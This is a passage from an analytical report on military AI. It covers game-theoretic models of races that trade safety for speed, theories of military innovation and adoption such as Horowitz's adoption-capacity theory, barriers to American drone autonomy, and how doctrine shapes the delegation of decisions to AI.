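In this model, whether a race is most dangerous when the states are closely matched depends on how hostile they are to each other and how well the trailing state's technology works.

Suppose the leader is about to win. A laggard at level 1 can wait and lose, which is worth −e, or gamble on the weak version, which is worth −δ0 − eσ1. With the numbers above, gambling is better if e is greater than 0.20/0.50, or 0.4. Catching up to level 2 would have made the same state less dangerous, because it could have deployed an equally capable version with a 5 percent chance of disaster instead of 20 percent.

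The laggard also needs a reasonable chance of success. If its weapon failed harmlessly 75 percent of the time, it would gamble only if enmity (e) were above 0.8. A state too far behind to have a reasonable chance gives up. When enmity or the laggard's capability is low, the usual intuition is right, because the laggard waits until it catches up, and then both states deploy.

A reckless laggard can also make the leader less careful, because the leader may deploy a riskier version than it would like in order to win before the laggard causes a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related result with a different model, in which two states decide whether to pause work on superintelligent AI. In one of four possible outcomes, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races on because it sees a chance to overtake.

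Other countries might reduce the danger either by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as general advice. They prefer reducing enmity, which never increases the risk in the outcomes they study. In a companion paper, *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager consider a deal in which the laggard stays out of the race and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return.

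### What states gain and lose by knowing where they stand

A government acts on where it believes it stands relative to its rivals, even if it is wrong. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States thought it was behind, but by 1961 American officials had learned that it was ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

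*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, online 2023, print 2024) uses this case to illustrate a model of what happens when states can or cannot see each other's progress. The model extends the first formal model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. A safe success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

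If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses its safety level based on its lead over the second team. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can win only by dropping to just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of about 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it half of 0.6, which is also 0.3, so it has no reason to undercut. If the leader were any safer, the second team would undercut it. The leader therefore accepts a 40 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.1, it would accept an 80 percent chance.

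Armstrong and colleagues found that everyone is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues qualify this by allowing for luck. In their model, a higher score makes victory more likely but not certain, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much more likely. If decisiveness is 1, a state that gives up 0.1 of its safety against an evenly matched rival raises its chance of winning from 50 percent to 52.5 percent, which makes cutting corners barely worthwhile. If decisiveness is 10, its chance rises to 73 percent, and cutting corners becomes very tempting.

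States that know each other's progress compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they are close. In an example with high enmity, open information is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. At a decisiveness of 6, a state that gives up 0.1 of safety raises its chance of winning to about 65 percent. Openness should therefore help most early on, when nobody is sure what works. It is more dangerous near the end of the race, when both sides can see that a little more speed will decide it.

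The historical cases fit this pattern only loosely. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, the Americans saw that they were close behind. They rushed a launch that failed in December, then succeeded in January. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they do not test it, and the missile case shows a rapid build-up rather than a decision to skip safety work. They also note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Rivalry therefore cannot explain all of the project's risk-taking.

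### Whether fear of a shared disaster restrains both sides

In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a sufficiently terrible disaster makes both states careful, because they measure enmity relative to the disaster. If the disaster became twice as bad, an e of 0.6 would fall to 0.3, and the state in the table would switch from the strong version to the weak one.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the disaster makes no difference once a race is under way. Suppose that a new AI system, if it works, is worth 100 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10, and there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which each state loses 200. The state that goes first can expect 50 − 100 − 10, or −60. The state that lets its rival go first can expect −100, because it shares the disaster and has no chance of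 the prize. Both would rather go first, even though they expect to lose by it. If each state lost 2,000 in the disaster instead, the payoffs would be −960 and −1,000, and going first would still be better by 40.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that AI companies may race for the same reason, even when they expect success to do more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it joined the race, so the company may as well try to win.

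Tan assumes that if one state holds back, the other deploys anyway, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster, so restraint achieves nothing. If holding back led the rival to wait as well, even for a while, it would reduce the chance of disaster, and the size of the disaster would again affect the decision. The result also changes if one system is safer than the other. The worse the disaster would be, the more reason a state has to go first if it thinks its own system is safer. Tan calls this the saviour premium. By the same formula, a state that thought its rival's system was safer would have a reason to let the rival go first, but few governments are likely to think this about an enemy.

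Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study what happens when each side can see the other slow down and can respond. They model two companies that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Once the leading company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike at any time and end both companies' profits. Whether the companies race depends on how likely a disaster is. In one example, racing is the only stable outcome when the effective disaster rate is below 0.5 per unit of time. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint are stable. Above 1, racing is no longer stable, because a company gains by pausing for a while even if its rival always races.

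The middle range is the most worrying. Both companies would prefer mutual restraint, but neither can achieve it alone, because slowing down against a rival that always races only gives up the lead. Restraint in this range also requires each side to quickly detect when the other speeds up. If capabilities stay hidden for too long, a company benefits from cheating because it can build a large lead before its rival reacts.

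Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, military AI is a hard case, because when an army makes its drones autonomous by changing a rule, its rival may not find out until the drones attack. The conditions for restraint are then closer to those in Tan's model, where nobody can respond in time, than to those in a model where both sides watch each other's progress.

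### How well the assumptions fit armed forces

The models treat a state as a single decision-maker that weighs risks against rewards, although ministries, armed services and manufacturers often want different things. Even individuals may not weigh risks and rewards the way the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people race by repeatedly choosing between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps that also paid more immediately. Each unsafe move raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

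People played no more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The opponent's behavior had the strongest influence. Among players who were level and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80 percent. People who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, as the laggard result would suggest, but this finding is fragile because the researchers had not planned to test it and it was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The 338 participants were not governments, and their risks were private. Still, if officials resemble them, competition could push states past the point where the gamble is worth taking.

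The models also assume that a state knows the chance of disaster, which an army does not know if it hasn't tested the weapon in realistic conditions. With the earlier numbers and an enmity of 0.6, the strong version is the better choice if its chance of disaster is below 32 percent. A state that believed the chance was 20 percent when it was 40 would choose the strong version and be worse off than with the weak one. Skipping tests to save time makes this mistake more likely.

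The model by Stafford and colleagues also assumes that a state learns as quickly by waiting as by using the technology, which favours caution. CSIS's warning against indefinite caution assumes that states learn faster by using it. If CSIS is right, a state that waits falls further behind, and the case for early use is stronger than the model suggests. The best response might then be to use the weak version early, where its failures do little damage.

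The prize is probably smaller than it is in the models. Few weapons decide a rivalry, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting over a weapon like a new fighter jet, because coming second would be only slightly worse than winning. An army that is losing ground may still see the next few months as decisive. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to measure how strongly competition encourages racing, but only for AI developers, and none of these models includes a comparable estimate for weapons.

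The assumption that both states suffer the disaster fits software that might start a war by misreading a crisis. It also fits President Eisenhower's decision to let commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons without asking him first, but not a drone that attacks the wrong truck. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold when only the state that deploys the weapon is harmed, although a state then has no reason to act first to prevent a rival's accident.

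The model leaves out harm that falls mostly on civilians in a war zone, whom neither government might count fully. The single-round formula suggests that if a state felt only a tenth of the harm its weapon caused, the level of enmity at which it would do better with the strong version would fall from one third to one thirtieth. Such a state would use the more dangerous weapon against almost any rival.

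## How money and organisation limit what militaries adopt

To adopt a new weapon, armed forces have to pay for it, train people to use it and often reorganise around it, and some fail at this for decades. The race models leave out these steps and assume that a government can deploy a weapon as soon as it decides to. If the steps are equally hard for military AI, competitive pressure could raise budgets for years before it changes who makes decisions in the field.

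### Adoption-capacity theory

Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who later ran the Pentagon office behind the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, developed an influential theory of these limits. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. A state that has bought the hardware has adopted the innovation only once it can fight in the new way.

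Financial intensity is the money and other resources needed to adopt an innovation. Horowitz judges it mainly by the price of each unit, and counts an innovation as less financially intensive if civilians use the same technology. His *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) gives the example of railways, which companies had their own reasons to build and which also let armies move quickly. Stealth technology has only military uses, so governments have to pay for all of it.

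Organisational capital is a military's ability to change its doctrine, education and training. Nobody can observe it directly, so Horowitz uses three indicators, which YRIS's *Book Review*, from a student journal at Yale, describes:

- Critical task focus is how narrowly a force defines its job, judged from its internal documents. In Vietnam, the US Army treated overwhelming firepower as the job itself, so it measured success in enemy bodies and was slow to learn counterinsurgency.
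- Experimentation is how much of its budget a force spends on trying out new ways of fighting.
- Organisational age is the time since the state last changed regime or lost a major war. In an older force, more people can veto a change, and more of them owe their rank to the old methods.

Horowitz estimates how much organisational capital an innovation requires by looking at how much its first user had. The measurement has to predate the innovation, because otherwise any military that succeeded would count as capable and the theory would be circular. The YRIS reviewer thinks the theory still risks being circular because Horowitz never defines organisational capital precisely, and adds that an old organisation may have survived because it adapts well.

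The theory predicts how states respond once a first user has shown what an innovation can do, as the United States did with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima. Other states can try to adopt it, try to counter it, ally with a state that has it, or stay neutral. The more money or reorganisation an innovation requires, the fewer states adopt it and the longer they take.

Expensive innovations favour states that are already rich, but innovations that require reorganisation can hurt leading powers by turning their well-practised routines into what Horowitz called "a virtual albatross" in CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010). The first state to reorganise successfully also keeps its lead for longer, because rivals can't copy a way of working as easily as they can buy a machine.

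### Carriers and nuclear weapons

Carrier warfare is expensive and requires navies to reorganise extensively. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the world's best at battleship warfare and at first used carrier aircraft mainly to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. In 2018 Horowitz judged that China, after two decades of work, was only starting to become competent at it.

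Most other countries overwhelmingly preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles to carriers, according to Horowitz's finding, quoted in Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of his book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*. The number of adopters depends partly on what he counts as success. The YRIS reviewer argues that France's slightly smaller carrier should count too.

Nuclear weapons are also very expensive, but they require little reorganisation, because even a crude bomb makes its owner far more powerful. The theory therefore predicts that cost will be the main obstacle, and that this obstacle will shrink as knowledge spreads and more scientists gain experience. A state can also spread the cost over many years. Many countries that could have built a bomb instead relied on American protection and accepted the obligations of an alliance.

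North Korea fits Horowitz's theory less well, since it built nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies. South Korea had a nuclear programme but dropped it when the United States extended its nuclear protection. In both cases, how threatened the state felt seems to have mattered at least as much as what it could afford. Horowitz does not deny that threats matter, but his theory mainly explains which states can adopt an innovation, and explains much less about which ones want to.

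### Whether need can overcome weak organisation

The book used suicide bombing as its test of an innovation that is cheap but organisationally demanding. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, an article Horowitz published the same year, gives $150 as the often-cited cost of a bomb, but the organisation has to recruit and train people for a mission they will not survive. Horowitz expected older groups with settled methods to find this hardest. Of 233 terrorist groups, 41 adopted the tactic, and newer groups were more likely to do so. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, both well established before the 1980s, did not adopt it.

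Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014). They concluded that it does not support the theory once the problems in Horowitz's research design are fixed, and that groups adopted the tactic because they needed a way to hurt a technologically superior enemy.

Gilli and Gilli's main objection is to how Horowitz measured a group's age. He counted the years from its founding to 2006, even if it had dissolved long before. A group that existed only in 1983 therefore scored 23, and one that existed only in 2005 scored 1, although both lasted a year. Gilli and Gilli (2015) point out in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* that 18 of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing were founded after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These groups may have used it because it was the obvious tactic by then, rather than because young organisations are flexible.

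They also tried using a group's size instead of its age, reasoning that large organisations find disruptive change harder. Size either made no difference or made adoption more likely. To measure need, they used the number of armoured vehicles the enemy had per hundred soldiers. Groups with more heavily mechanised enemies were more likely to adopt suicide bombing. With this measure included, Horowitz's age variable lost statistical significance in seven of nine analyses.

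Horowitz replied that armoured vehicles are a poor guide to how well a state protects its police stations or buses, and that the vehicle data end in 2001, before most suicide attacks. The Gillis concede that the measure is imperfect but note that 76.7 percent of attacks hit military, police or political targets, which governments usually guard. Neither side has a good measure of what it wants to study. The retest weakens Horowitz's evidence more than it establishes the rival explanation.

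If the Gillis are right, an urgent need can overcome weak organisation. But what holds for a small armed group may not hold for an army of several hundred thousand, and the Gillis have argued elsewhere that organisational challenges slow the spread of drone warfare. Ukraine is a closer comparison. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) that some of Ukraine's most senior leaders at first resisted small attack drones as too primitive, but gave way when the alternative was to lose more territory.

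Ukrainian volunteers also fielded useful military AI software in weeks, while the Pentagon often struggled to do the same despite having far more time and money, according to CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* (2023). This supports Gillis, but Horowitz would also expect it, because volunteer groups are young organisations with few habits to unlearn. Ukraine had both a desperate need and many new organisations, so its experience cannot show which mattered more.

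### Engines, electricity and AI

Horowitz's 2018 article applies the theory to AI, which he compares to the combustion engine and electricity because it improves many kinds of equipment. Training an advanced system requires expensive computers, but a finished program is cheap to run and copy. If military AI grows out of commercial products, it should spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces. If the most important uses require research specifically for the military, the leading armed forces should keep their advantage for longer.

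So far, much of the technology has come from commercial companies, so a country does not need its own advanced chip industry to field a drone that recognises trucks. Maven, the main American targeting program, now includes commercial language models such as Anthropic's Claude. Russia and Ukraine have put Nvidia's Jetson computers in their drones, and Steckler reports that Russia gets them through grey-market suppliers.

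Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, and Allan Dafoe, a co-author of the race model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, doubt that AI will even out military power between states. In *Engines of power* (2023), they treat AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and needs changes in other technologies before it has its full effect. They expect such a technology to affect armed forces only after a long delay, through many separate applications and more productive factories. They expect the biggest gains to go to states whose civilian economies supply plenty of engineers, companies and infrastructure.

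Their evidence is the history of electricity. Observers in the 1880s and 1890s imagined engines that would shock whole armies and electric rays that would revolutionise war, but armed forces got searchlights, electrically fired guns, telephones and radio. Even the leading militaries did not adopt key electrical innovations widely until just before the First World War, decades after the first practical generators.

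In 1904 Russia became the first country to jam an enemy's radio in combat, but its weak electrical industry kept it from exploiting electricity as fully as Britain did. Ding and Dafoe calculate that Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. Yet Russia kept pace with Britain in submarines, a narrower technology, so a generally backward military is unlikely to be the only reason it lagged in using electricity.

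Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz partly about what counts as adoption. Horowitz considers how fast other states can copy an algorithm, while Ding and Dafoe ask whether AI has improved a whole military, and both could be right. A state can delegate decisions to AI one application at a time. Russia can let the V2U choose targets without having the industry to put good AI in its logistics, training and headquarters. The long delay Ding and Dafoe describe is therefore a reason to expect militaries as a whole to change slowly, but only weak evidence that every dangerous use will arrive slowly. The delay may also be shorter this time, because a software update can reach thousands of existing machines, whereas electrification required rebuilding factories.

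### Which uses meet the least resistance

Horowitz distinguishes AI that helps people do their current jobs from AI that changes which jobs matter. Maven began as software for labelling drone video, which did not threaten any high-status profession. The X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, might have taken work from pilots. The United States never funded it for service, and Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance.

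The table applies the two measures to four uses of AI. The ratings are inferences from Horowitz's argument and from recent evidence, not scores he published.

| Use | Cost | Reorganisation needed | What moves to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that proposes targets | High to develop, low to extend to more users | Low, because analysts and commanders keep their jobs | The choice of which targets people consider |
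| Terminal guidance for drones | Low, at most a few hundred dollars a drone | Low, because pilots still choose the target | The last stretch of the flight |
| Swarms | Low per drone, high for a large force | High, with new units, supply chains and control of airspace | The division of work, and possibly the choice of targets |
| Automated command | Uncertain, because it depends on sensors and networks | Very high, because commanders give up authority | Orders to many units at once |

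Software that proposes targets has already had a large effect. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, said that object-recognition software raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. The official's figures measure output rather than accuracy, but unless the staff grew fiftyfold, people had much less time for each target.

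Terminal guidance is nearly as easy to adopt. Steckler puts the price of The Fourth Law's guidance module at $300, well above the $50 to $100 that The Decoder reported. Even at $300, a module that raised a $500 drone's hit rate from 15 to 75 percent would cut the cost per hit by about two thirds.

Swarms are less advanced. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated", and Steckler found that Ukrainian swarms still operated under at least one pilot. An army using them in large numbers would have to keep them from colliding with helicopters and artillery shells, allocate radio frequencies and supply huge numbers of batteries. With hundreds of systems in use at once, Ukrainian units already suffer from friendly fire and interference.

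Automated command would disrupt an army more than other uses of AI. Horowitz expects even partly autonomous battle-management systems to require new specialisms and promotion routes for people who understand both operations and the software. The officers who would have to approve the change would also lose some of their own control, since a general gives up much more when software decides where a brigade goes than when it labels video.

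This suggests that delegation will usually arrive first through cheap software that fits into existing jobs, though nobody has tested this directly. Such software needs no new units and threatens few careers, so few people have a reason to stop it. It can take over more decisions without any change to the organisation chart. An officer who approved ten targets a day may now approve a hundred on the software's advice, and no official document would describe this as delegation.

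Automated ship defences are a partial exception. Navies adopted them decades ago, even though the systems are expensive and take over the decision to fire. But navies already had air-defence crews, so adoption required less reorganisation, and a missile that arrives within 31 seconds creates a very strong need for automation. Cost seems to matter less than reorganisation when a state is rich and the threat is obvious.

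Cheap software can also meet resistance. In 2024, during the US Navy's fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement, a warship captain postponed an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat, a defence official told Steckler. The navy had not given the crew the doctrine and training to trust it. Postponing the update did little harm because the ship could still fight with its old software, a fallback that a drone unit losing most of its drones to jamming doesn't have.

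States can also respond to a rival's AI without handing decisions to AI themselves, just as most navies built submarines instead of carriers. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms, and both sides in Ukraine use inflatable decoys and smokescreens. Decoys are cheap and require little reorganisation, so if the theory is right, many states will probably choose them. This weakens the claim that competitive pressure forces a state to match its rival's autonomy.

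### What has slowed American drones

Steckler uses autonomous drones as a case study of the obstacles between a working prototype and widespread use in the US military. He interviewed officials, engineers and people with experience in Ukraine, and grouped the obstacles into eight categories: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight of missions.

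Culture caused much of the trouble in the case Steckler knows best. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired Apache attack helicopters with drones, and its commander said that this raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army tried to make the pairing permanent with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone that took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches could handle. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war. The Army nevertheless continued the effort until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion partly for persisting with it.

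The episode suggests that an organisation can be slow to change without being cautious. The Army resisted a new way of fighting, then refused to abandon a bad version of it because officers who reported success got promoted and junior leaders had no good way to report failure. An army like this could be slow to adopt AI and also slow to withdraw a system that makes mistakes.

Replicator, which the Biden administration launched in 2023, shows how bureaucracy and industry can hinder a direct order from the top. It was meant to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, mostly Switchblade drones at roughly $100,000 each, compared with less than $1,000 for most expendable drones in Ukraine. The programme had no budget of its own, so it depended on the armed services' money and contracts, and a committee of officers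 chose the aircraft. Units also received no new doctrine on how to fight with the drones.

American factories were also a constraint, because the United States depends on China for drone batteries and rare earth minerals. One manufacturer told Steckler that components cost "literally 100 times" more without Chinese parts. Technical limits matter too, since the best object-recognition software performs roughly 30 percent worse on the small computers that drones carry than in the laboratory.

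These obstacles can change. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and the drone was in combat less than a year later. Steckler expects that a total war with a rival such as China would weaken most of the obstacles, but would not create missing factories overnight or make it simple to fit new systems into a large force. He thinks the United States might not have time to catch up once such a war began.

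Steckler's evidence comes mainly from interviews, personal experience and selected cases, so it can show how adoption fails but not how often. His statement that all unmanned systems still need at least one pilot is hard to reconcile with what Ukrainian technicians found in the V2U. His conclusions are most convincing for the American military, which was not fighting for its survival in any of these cases.

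Most of the barriers slow the purchase and use of new drones but do much less to stop an army from giving more autonomy to drones it already owns. Oversight limits delegation most directly, and leaders can loosen it by order. Pilots told Steckler that permission to fire took about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s, so the delay depended heavily on the rules in force. Steckler still finds it hard to foresee commanders soon losing their authority to approve the use of force.

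### Building the missing organisation

The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to remove several of these barriers at once. It would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters, with some of the powers that normally belong to a service such as the Army. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, a year and a day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it. That schedule is much shorter than the twelve years the Army took to replace its fitness test.

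In Horowitz's terms, the Pentagon is trying to create organisational capital through a new command that has no old methods to defend. The memo, dated 30 November 2026, also called for the services to receive directions on robotics career fields by 4 December. Those fields could give drone specialists a route to promotion that does not depend on pilots or tank officers. With control over purchasing, the command might avoid the problem faced by Replicator, whose managers had to rely on other people's budgets.

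None of this is certain to work. Congress would have to authorise a new unified command, although according to the memo the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. Centralised control also did not prevent more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth in the F-35 fighter programme, which a single office has run since 2001. And a new headquarters would solve only part of the problem Horowitz described in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the future of warfare*. He worried that American companies would lead in AI while the government lagged behind because of old bureaucracy, budgeting systems and its relations with Congress.

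If the command does succeed, it could make premature delegation either less or more likely. Specialists who work with autonomous weapons every day may learn the weapons' faults sooner than a helicopter squadron that receives one unfamiliar drone. But Horowitz's work on critical tasks suggests that a force that confuses its methods with its purpose finds it hard to change course. The memo's mission statement refers to building unmanned systems rapidly, cheaply and at scale, but does not mention reliability. A command with that mission could come to measure its success by the number of autonomous weapons it fields, much as the Army in Vietnam used body counts.

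## How doctrine and command habits slow or speed delegation

Armed forces that can afford AI and reorganise around it still have to settle which decisions it may make. Doctrine sets out who should decide what, and officers rely on habits formed over their careers where it leaves room for judgement. Scholars of military change disagree about how much a rival's progress influences it.

### Who makes a military change

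In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, the political scientist Barry Posen used two theories to compare France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. Organisation theory holds that armed forces prefer familiar routines, which make war more predictable and protect the people who have mastered them. Balance-of-power theory predicts that political leaders who see a growing threat will overrule their generals, usually with help from a maverick officer who knows the technology. Posen found balance-of-power theory more useful. In late 1937, for example, the British government made the Royal Air Force, whose leaders wanted bombers, give priority to fighters. Posen's account implies that a growing threat will change doctrine little if civilian leaders leave military matters to the military.

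Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1994), which draws mainly on American cases, gives civilians and rivals a smaller role in military innovation. A reviewer summarised its findings as showing that innovation owed little to civilian leaders or to better intelligence about likely enemies, and came more easily in peacetime than in war. Rosen argues that respected senior officers protect a new way of fighting by creating a promotion route for younger officers who practise it, so change takes roughly as long as those officers take to reach high rank. Admiral William Moffett, for example, helped secure a 1926 law that reserved command of American aircraft carriers for officers qualified in aviation.

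In *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), Dima Adamsky compares how the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel responded to precision weapons and the sensors and computers that guide them. He attributes the differences between their responses to culture. Soviet theorists worked out how such weapons would transform war before Soviet industry could supply them. The Americans developed the weapons for about a decade before they rethought how to fight. Israel used them in battle before the other two did, but was the last to develop a theory about them.

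Soldiers can also change how they fight before doctrine changes. Germany designed its 88-millimetre gun to shoot down aircraft, but German crews in the Spanish Civil War used it against tanks. A German army review in 1937 dismissed it as an anti-tank weapon, yet it became one of the best known of the Second World War. A drone crew that stopped checking each target would likewise be changing practice ahead of doctrine.

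| Account | What brings change | What it implies for AI as a threat grows |
|---|---|---|
| Posen | Civilians who overrule the military | Sudden pushes from political leaders, and resistance from the services |
| Rosen | Officers' careers | Little effect on the pace until AI specialists reach senior rank |
| Adamsky | Culture | Countries with the same technology delegate different decisions |
| Change from below | Units with an urgent problem | Fast, informal delegation in combat, ahead of doctrine |

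By the mid-2000s most scholars in this field had rejected the idea that fear of a rival's capabilities is enough to cause innovation. They treated such fear as a background condition at most.

All these accounts explain why armed forces change, but not whether they test first. Premature delegation seems most likely where Posen is right, because the politicians who demand speed will not operate the weapon and may know little about how it fails. It seems least likely where Rosen is right, because slow change gives specialists years to find the faults.

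### How France held on to its decisions

Interwar France shows that a growing threat does not always make an army delegate. French doctrine called for "methodical battle", in which, as Small Wars Journal describes it, units moved obediently from one line on the map to the next on a strict timetable. French leaders thought modern firepower made this much control necessary. According to History of War's review of Robert Doughty's *The Seeds of Disaster*, the doctrine rested on the assumption that the next war would resemble the last years of the First World War. Germany rearmed openly from 1935, but the French army kept the same basic approach when it reissued its main manual in 1936.

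German doctrine gave junior commanders a goal and left them to work out how to reach it. On 13 May 1940 German infantry crossed the river Meuse at Sedan. The local French counterattack started only the next morning, after German tanks had crossed too. Posen argues that the two countries' doctrines differed because French politicians mostly left the subject to their generals, while Hitler backed the officers who wanted fast tank divisions.

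In *Imagining War* (1999), Elizabeth Kier offers a cultural explanation. French politicians cut military service to one year in 1928, and French officers believed that conscripts with so little training could manage only a tightly controlled defence. Another army might have drawn a different conclusion from the same law. Douglas Porch, in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, disputes that doctrine caused the defeat and blames France and Britain for carrying out their doctrines badly. Even if Porch is right about the defeat, five years of visible German rearmament did not persuade the French army to loosen its control.

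France probably suffered from keeping decisions too high in the chain of command, so the case also supports those who think delay is the greater danger today. But the German army delegated to officers it had trained for years to understand what their superiors wanted. An army that delegates to software can't be as confident that it will act as commanders intend unless it tests the software thoroughly.

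### American civilians push, and also hold back

Posen's account fits the timing of recent American policy well. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the civilian deputy defense secretary, ordered the military to make its targeting program Maven a "program of record", which gives it stable funding, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," Good Morning America (2026) reported. *Drawing the Line* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told a Senate hearing in May that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons needed updating. He cited better technology, the changing threat and lessons from the war with Iran, so competition was one of several reasons.

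Civilian orders do not always produce results. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Civilians also set limits. President Trump said in April that he would not let AI make lethal decisions. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, but also proposed rules that stress human judgment. Posen's theory predicts that civilians will intervene when they feel threatened, but it does not establish that they will all push in the same direction.

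Rosen would look for new career paths, but the Pentagon has only begun to plan them for robotics. American officers typically become colonels after about 22 years, so an officer who entered such a field in 2027 would reach that rank around 2049. Militaries already use AI in targeting, so its adoption there has not depended on these careers. Rosen's account may still explain the narrower question of how long it will take before the generals who approve AI weapons have used such weapons themselves.

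The order of events also resembles what Adamsky found, with the Americans again using the technology well before they rewrote their doctrine for it. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that Project Maven began to bring AI into the Pentagon's work nearly a decade ago. The U.S. Air Force's *Recently Published Doctrine* page lists a note on AI from April 2025, and the military approved its revised targeting doctrine a year later.

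Habits may also be changing from below. More than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, within five months of its launch and set up hundreds of thousands of AI agents, according to Fudan University. Most of this is probably office work, but it means that many staff officers are getting used to acting on a machine's output before anyone has taught them when not to.

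### Whether the motive is rivalry or the safety of troops

A state may automate for reasons that have little to do with rivals. In *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald attribute much of the United States' choice of unmanned systems to beliefs, especially that machines should take risks in place of troops and that technology was about to revolutionise war. Advocates inside the government secured funding for systems that reflected these beliefs, and each service preferred systems that fit its identity.

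The history of American drones gives their argument some support. The United States bought most of its Predator and Reaper drones during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, when its enemies had nothing comparable, so a race with another state's drones cannot explain the purchases. In the 1960s, the United States wanted both to watch its rivals and to avoid losing pilots. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and captured its pilot, the United States developed unmanned aircraft that later photographed China and North Vietnam.

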